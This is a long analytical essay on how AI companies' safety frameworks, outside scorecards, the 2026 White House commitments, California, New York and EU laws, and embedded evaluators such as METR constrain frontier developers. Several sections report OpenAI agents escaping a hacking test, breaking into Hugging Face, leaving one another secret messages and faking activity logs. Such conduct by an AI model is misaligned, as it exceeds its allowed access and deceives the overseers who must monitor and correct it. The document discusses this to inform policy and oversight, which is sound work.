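Karnofsky would probably object to part of this standard. Aviation has decades of accident records for estimating probabilities, but an AI company asked for the yearly chance of a catastrophe would largely be guessing, and its staff could spend weeks defending the guess. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

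The 54% figure is a partial answer to that objection, because each practice behind it has already been written down by at least one company. But no company has adopted them all, and the calculation doesn't account for practices that may need the same staff. If Shah is right that a developer can make only a few safety improvements at a time, a company might be unable to reach 54% without neglecting something else. This matters least for governance, because appointing a risk officer or giving internal auditors a role takes little of a safety researcher's time. Governance is also where the gap between the median and the best existing answers is largest.

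Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that a written commitment may not match what a company does. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. If a company doesn't publish a record of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. The researchers conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

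### The July 2026 study of weakened commitments

In July 2026, NPR stations carried WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which reported that leading AI companies had backed away from safety commitments. The study was the summer edition of the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year.

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, news reports, test results and a survey. Five companies answered the survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then gave letter grades in six areas covering 37 indicators, although not every expert graded every area. Each expert could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

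| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" here means a company's preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, including its plans for keeping control of them.

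According to the reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to specified dangers. One reviewer pointed to a provision that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, and judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The Future of Life Institute says in its two-page summary that the companies retreated while publicly calling for a pause, although they called only for a pause that rivals would join.

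A company that openly weakens a pledge and follows the new version has not broken its written policy, even if people who relied on the old version have a fair complaint. The study is therefore better evidence that pause commitments do not last than that companies break them while they are in force. xAI's releases of models that exceeded its own honesty limit are closer to plain breaches.

The grades do not measure whether companies keep their promises. Anthropic's framework got the best grade, a B-, about four months after the company dropped its commitment to pause. The reviewers judged it the most detailed framework, with definitions, thresholds and accounts of how harm could happen. One of them also said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both judgements can be correct, but readers cannot learn of the second from the grade alone.

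The choice of graders matters too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the panel's members share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair objection to some of the indicators, but Mistral had no safety framework, and a company that releases its weights can still publish one.

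### Whether a good score predicts good conduct

OpenAI's case raises doubts about these measures. The company had the highest score in the study of the White House commitments. It also led the risk assessment area of the July index, where reviewers credited its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. On 8 July, the day after Axios covered the index, OpenAI's agents reached the internet during a hacking test, and by the end of that week they had broken into Hugging Face.

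One accident cannot discredit a scoring system, and a company that tests more has more chances of an accident during a test. But graders could not see some of the relevant information in this case. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before the break-in. That information was in company emails. The Future of Life Institute says it must assume that companies' official reports are true, and that it cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this.

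The reviewers' comments were a better guide than the grade to what happened at Hugging Face, where an internal prototype model did most of the damage. The reviewers had warned that companies were neglecting the risks of using models internally, and that OpenAI had finished some outside testing only after a period of broad internal use. They recommended assessing internal risks before such use began.

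### What the scores encourage companies to do

The institute wants its index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and cited the growing number of responses. Tegmark has an interest in saying so, and answering a questionnaire is weak evidence that a company has changed its safety work.

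If the pressure works, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that companies will shift effort toward what graders can see. Some of the index's indicators are only remotely connected to preventing harm. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The panel gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud some credit on frameworks for signing safety commitments, although neither has published a framework.

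The grading method also rewards easy improvements. The overall grade is the average of six areas, so raising information sharing from D to B adds a third of a grade point, the same as raising existential safety from D to B, which could require years of research. On its website, the Future of Life Institute introduces its advice to each company as ways to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of that advice would be valuable, such as ending OpenAI leadership's power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. But a company that cared mainly about its grade would start with the easiest items.

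SaferAI's scores have a similar weakness. A company could gain points by replacing "may consider" with a firm promise that it later rewrites. Strong wording would also earn Anthropic more credit than Google, although Shah thinks Google's statements are trustworthy because it is cautious about making commitments.

Trying to score well with outside graders could take time away from safety work, but probably not much. Lawyers and policy staff can write most of the documents that graders look for, and no company has reported moving researchers to improve a score. The scores are more likely to mislead outsiders, who may assume that a company with a well-written policy is safe.

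### Habryka's objection and the case for detailed scorecards

In a 2025 discussion of xAI's framework, Habryka objected to judging companies by such documents at all. He thought most frameworks had little effect on what companies do, and that some companies wrote theirs to make the public feel safer than it should. He preferred to judge companies by which laws they lobby for and how openly their leaders talk about catastrophic risk, because he expected those to have more effect on whether anyone builds dangerously capable systems.

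He added, however, that keeping a promise matters even when the thing promised is unimportant. He therefore criticised xAI for missing its own deadline to update its framework, though he cared little about the contents. A company that ignores small promises gives outsiders less reason to believe its large ones. This suggests judging a company by listing every dated or measurable promise it has made and recording whether it delivered. None of the three groups has done this systematically.

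A critic of xAI's framework argued that such documents are worth reading closely. If a company declares a model safe based on badly designed tests, that is evidence about its competence or honesty. If its framework doesn't mention misaligned models, or mentions them without a plan, the company has probably not prepared for them. These signs are informative even if today's models are harmless, because they suggest how the company will respond when a model is dangerous.

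The two disagree mainly about how much a company's preparation can achieve. Habryka doubts that anything today's AI companies might plausibly do would make it safe to build systems much smarter than people. If he is right, differences between frameworks hardly matter, and only slowing down does. His opponent thinks preparation could reduce the danger, so the differences are worth measuring. The July index covers part of what Habryka asks for, since its indicators include companies' positions on regulation and their openness about extreme risks. The reviewers found that reassuring public statements by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their commercial conduct or their stance on legislation.

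The case for scorecards is strongest for detailed ones, such as AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's project examining how companies try to avert catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues argue that a specific criticism tells a company what to fix, and that one company's good practice refutes another's claim that the practice is impossible. An overall grade would not have conveyed, for example, the complaint on the AI Lab Watch site that xAI's honesty test had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

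Detailed assessments take a lot of work, however, and companies rewrite their policies quickly. According to the Future of Life Institute, AI Lab Watch was last updated in September 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI's pause and the accidents of 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings as recently as July 2026.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a new set of promises to the White House. President Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI.

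Duball summarises the document's four points. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. The staff responsible should have enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. Outside evaluators should assess the company, and an independent board committee should review internal reports on how the controls are working.

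Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

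*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force first met in October. The task force commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and told Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, to set up ways of reporting incidents.

The original document contained no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

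| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is complying |

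These promises remain voluntary, but they improve on those of 2023 in some respects. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and allow the public to verify the results. The White House chose six companies this time, fewer than in 2023. Five of them had also signed the 2023 commitments, xAI is new, and Microsoft and Amazon are absent. All four points concern the safety of advanced models, whereas a company could earn credit under the 2023 commitments for watermarking or supporting climate research. The new promises also include dates, and outsiders should be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31.

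The quality of the work will be harder to check. Stan points out that the auditors have no set date to finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, meet the deadline, and give the auditor little to examine for months. The companies also set the "minimum internal standards" themselves, so a company with low standards could meet them more easily than one with high standards. The 2023 commitments at least named protecting model weights as a specific task.

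The accord's effect will vary by company. Anthropic already commissions outside reviews of its compliance, and its policy provides for external review of some Risk Reports, so hiring an auditor may be a small step. The July index suggests the effect will be larger elsewhere. Its reviewers found no formal audit at Google DeepMind and no advisory, audit or oversight body at xAI, and the institute advised Meta to set up auditing for its framework. At those companies, a competent auditor with good access could do more than additions to the written policy. But each company will hire its own auditor, and the reviewers had already warned that payments from Google DeepMind and OpenAI limited the independence of those companies' outside testers.

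## Laws that require companies to publish and follow a framework

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, whereas a company that misses a deadline in the Joint Commitment of September 2026 faces no penalty. New York will enforce a law similar to California's from January 2027, and the European Union's rules go further.

American legislators mostly turned existing practice into law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A year later he signed SB 53, another bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry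 practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals and finds that, across the states, the strictest bills failed while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. The early frameworks therefore served as a testbed for regulation, as Karnofsky says their originators wanted.

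### Who must do what

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for company staff, sets out the Californian and European rules side by side. The table also includes New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Large frontier developers | Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI |
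| What they publish | A framework, and a report on each new model | A more detailed framework | A framework, which they may shorten or redact |
| Time allowed for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but they must disclose whether they used it | Optional, with the same disclosure | Expected for most new frontier models |
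| Enforcer | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |

Companies can choose to follow the Code as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act's safety duties start at 10^25 operations used in training, a tenth of California's threshold. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the Act, and it may face more requests for information.

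California's law limits fines to $1 million per violation, which is probably less than OpenAI spent on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million.

The state laws may not last in their present form. According to CSIS, a December 2025 presidential order created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the administration wants a light federal law that would override them.

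### Keeping a promise or meeting a standard

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide what to promise. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. For each subject, the company must describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" it, and must then do what it has described. The law sets no threshold and no minimum strength for any safeguard. A company can also change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

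The EU Code specifies more of what a framework must contain. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must at least protect their models against non-state thieves and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself off the company's systems. But much of the Code relies on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", so some of the vagueness that was in the companies' documents is now in the regulator's.

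California's approach rewards modest, vague promises. Suppose a company makes 20 promises that an outsider could check and has an independent 5% chance of missing each one in a given year. Its chance of at least one violation that year is 64%. A rival that does the same safety work but promises only "appropriate safeguards" can defend almost anything it does. More ambitious promises would increase the first company's legal risk, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the rival's wording.

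The fines alone are too small to explain much caution, but a company preparing to sell shares has other reasons to avoid an official finding that it broke the law. xAI's conduct fits the prediction. Six months after the law took effect, the company dropped its numerical limit on lying by its models, though the reason may be that it had changed how it graded the test for lying.

There is still a good case for letting companies write their own frameworks. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench useless rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws while relying on companies' expertise. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive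 rules can. Karnofsky's warning about guessing wrong applies more strongly to a statute, which is harder to amend than a company policy. Under SB 53, a company can quickly drop a requirement from its framework, whether or not the requirement is useful.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original RAISE bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, follows California's law closely but gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. If the department demands exact thresholds, companies in New York will find it harder to satisfy the law with general wording. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that earlier drafts of California's law also let the Attorney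 General make rules about its definitions, but the final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the Legislature.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. The company had endorsed the law, partly because it preserved "flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a separate document and, two months later, removed the commitment to pause from the RSP.

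Separating the RSP from the compliance framework probably reduced the RSP's legal risk. If the old RSP had been Anthropic's only framework, SB 53 would still have let the company remove the pause commitment and explain why. But until it did, continuing to train a model that had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards could have broken state law. With a separate compliance document, Anthropic can argue that the RSP is voluntary and that the state enforces only the compliance document.

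That argument might fail, because the RSP also fits SB 53's definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic could therefore face a penalty for lying about whether it follows the RSP, even if breaking the RSP is lawful.

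The compliance document covers cyberattacks, for which the RSP has no threshold, so it is not simply a weaker copy. Keeping the RSP separate from legal compliance lets Anthropic set itself difficult goals there without risking a fine for missing them. But the state is then least able to enforce the goals that Karnofsky thinks will drive the most useful safety work. Staff must also keep the two documents consistent, and Karnofsky disliked the idea of working from two incompatible plans.

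### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card describes this as the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the complaint by the Midas Project, which argued that a High rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

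OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined High cyber abilities with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

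The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks without human help. It also said OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. OpenAI had published its interpretation in the system card released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had supported SB 53, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

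The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling on the complaint appears to be public. Even if OpenAI was wrong, it could have avoided the dispute by rewriting a sentence a week earlier, which would not have made the model any safer. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law's minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

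The accident at Hugging Face weakened OpenAI's defence for later models. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that the agents had worked independently for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. Johnston and several other experts thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI's framework required it to halt development. But Johnston acknowledged that the models might not have met the threshold, which refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", because it was unclear whether the flaws used at Hugging Face qualified. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about this, and it announced its suspicion about Astra two weeks later.

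### An accident that nobody had to report

SB 53 also did not cover the break-in itself. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The 15-day deadline therefore cannot explain why OpenAI went public so quickly.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control or theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Copying four private code repositories was far below that threshold.

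The remaining category, which fit more closely, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion arguably did not apply. State officials would still have had to decide that the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and they evidently did not.

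Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, though as its author he has an interest in saying so. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, but since the break-in they have called for a stronger SB 53.

In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's announcement of the subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), does not name SB 53, so the investigation may rest on other laws. No fine under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December.

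The lack of fines is hard to interpret because verification of compliance is weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because nobody checks compliance systematically. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

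### Which provisions are likely to reduce serious risk

Outside evaluation probably has the greatest potential, because companies otherwise judge themselves. Under the EU Code, signatories should engage qualified, independent evaluators for each new frontier model unless it is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. Evaluators should have enough computing power and staff, access to versions with few safeguards where appropriate, and a recommended minimum of 20 business days before release. That minimum partly addresses Shah's complaint that pre-launch testing is always rushed. It is also the most burdensome provision here, because four weeks matter to companies that release models every month or two, and the specialists who support the evaluators are the people a safety team can least spare.

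Industry has been most successful in resisting compulsory outside audits. CSIS reports that a requirement for outside evaluation met "fierce opposition" in New York and was dropped from the RAISE Act. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as a yearly audit of whether developers followed their own protocols, with extra time for the young auditing industry to grow. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes how Illinois has since made such audits compulsory, in a law that its governor signed on 6 July 2026. These audits would make it harder for developers to break their commitments unnoticed, but would not strengthen weak commitments.

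The rules on internal use also address a real risk, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. Every three months, they must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risks. This could push companies to do work they might otherwise postpone. But a company can propose another reasonable schedule, and a company that does little assessment will have little to report. The summaries are also confidential, so outside experts cannot point out what is missing.

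Whistleblower protection places almost no burden on a careful company and can reveal what no published report would, such as the staff warnings at OpenAI before the break-in. SB 53 gives special protection to employees in California who are responsible for assessing or managing risk. They may report a specific and substantial danger even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

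Late amendments to California's AI law narrowed who is eligible for its whistleblower protections, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. According to Kodama and Chen, other employees in California have protection when they report a violation of law. But because companies write their own frameworks, an engineer outside the risk team who discovers a danger that the framework does not mention may have no violation to report.

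Incident reports can only prevent repeat accidents, and their value depends on which incidents companies must report. The EU's list includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days, so it looks better suited than California's to the incidents of 2026. The Code also requires a root-cause analysis and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These take engineers' time, but OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish such analyses anyway, and other developers could learn from them.

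The exact reporting deadlines matter less. From January, a single serious incident could require one report within 72 hours in New York, another within 15 days in California and a third on the European timetable. The second and third reports would do little to improve safety, and staff might have to write them while still containing the problem. A shared form would remove most of this duplication.

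Some of the documentation rules are at the bottom of the list. For each new model, SB 53 requires a developer to publish the developer's web address, the model's release date, and the languages and types of output it supports. None of this makes a catastrophe less likely. But an assistant could write it in minutes, and a company can include it in the system card it already publishes, so it displaces almost no other work. The required summaries of risk assessments and published reasons for changing a framework are more useful. SaferAI had complained that companies weakened their commitments without clear explanations, and the law makes that harder while requiring little work.

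No company appears to have published what complying with these laws costs or which staff do the work. The harm from a demanding rule depends largely on whether the company hires people to meet it, as the earlier example of a team with a fixed number of weeks showed. Unusually, the EU Code addresses this directly by requiring signatories to give their risk management teams appropriate resources. "Appropriate" is also vague, but a regulator could at least ask how many people a company added when its duties grew.

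## Outside reviewers with access inside the companies

Illinois is the only American state that requires outside evaluation, but by late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let outside reviewers work inside their companies. Shah, who opposes promises fixed in advance, had recommended something similar, with a few well-informed outsiders spending a long time studying what a company does and then publishing their judgement.

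### The comparison with bank supervision

In Shah's interview with 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin suggested central banks as a model. Voters want to avoid financial crises but know little about how banks work, so politicians pay for experts at the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, who monitor banks' books and talk to the banks constantly. Shah called this "almost exactly the kind of model that I would want". A reviewer who knows the details can notice that a test has become useless and ask for a better one. Shah also expects outsiders to lack some of the biases of a company's own staff.

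In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. Anthropic repeated the comparison to bank supervisors when it brought in reviewers the following month.

Reviewers inside AI companies do daily work similar to that of bank supervisors but lack their legal power. By law, a bank has to admit its supervisors and show them its records, and the authorities can fine it or order it to change its practices. An AI company admits its reviewers by choice. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion."

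Bank supervisors can also act on what they learn without publishing it, and they usually keep their findings about individual banks confidential. METR's influence depends much more on publication, so METR loses more of it when a company removes evidence from METR's reports.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. They can use almost the same internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also provides them with computers and office space.

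METR will publish its results, and Anthropic cannot veto them, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic offered this access voluntarily, and no law requires it to let METR stay.

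Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Outside reviewers can see this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, which have less access and more limited rights to publish. It is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July.

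### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation has a defined subject to assess and gets access to what OpenAI agrees is needed for that work, which may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and models saved at different stages of training.

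| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI behaviour | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a later test of its monitoring planned | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
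| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In September, OpenAI had already listed time to fix problems before publication among its principles for assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives its users, who may want to know straight away.

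Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It has editorial control over its report, except that it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was such a model, so under these terms Transluce could not have published its findings about it. It could have reported them to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report.

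Apollo Research says it cannot publish what OpenAI employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact the evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls it essential that the team can publicly explain the limits on its work.

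Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its own access falls short, calling it "not comparable" to an employee's. The shorter pilots expire unless OpenAI renews them, so it can end them without expelling anyone. OpenAI has told Transluce that it intends to allow a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### METR's review of the misalignment risk

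METR had been reviewing Anthropic's safety claims for a year before the October announcement. Its latest review of the misalignment risk appeared on 20 October and concerned the August Risk Report. The Risk Report is 186 pages long, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic argued that the risk was low because its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive, undiscovered misalignment. It added that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if it was wrong about the models' alignment.

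In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

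A company's compliance record could note only that an outside reviewer agreed the risk was low. The reasons matter more than the verdict, because the models' limited ability is a temporary protection. If better models remove it, Anthropic will have to rely on the parts of its argument that METR found least convincing.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the access announced five days earlier. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

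### METR's assessment of faster AI research

For the second, much deeper assessment, METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with company staff and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

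METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR wrote that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

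METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but considered this estimate very uncertain too. On a simple reading, if the pace had doubled, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate.

METR also found that the August Risk Report had understated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor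 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's RSP threshold applies when the pace of progress doubles. The public version put the company below that threshold without showing how close it was. Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. METR's work may have encouraged the declaration, but the company had already warned investors that it was close.

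### What Anthropic redacted

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

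METR published its October review in full, although Anthropic had the right to veto it. In November, after Anthropic had announced that it would not veto METR's reports, METR lost most of its best evidence. The subject probably explains the difference, since METR was criticising an argument in October but needed figures that a competitor would like to have in November. A promise not to veto findings therefore helps little when the supporting evidence is commercially valuable.

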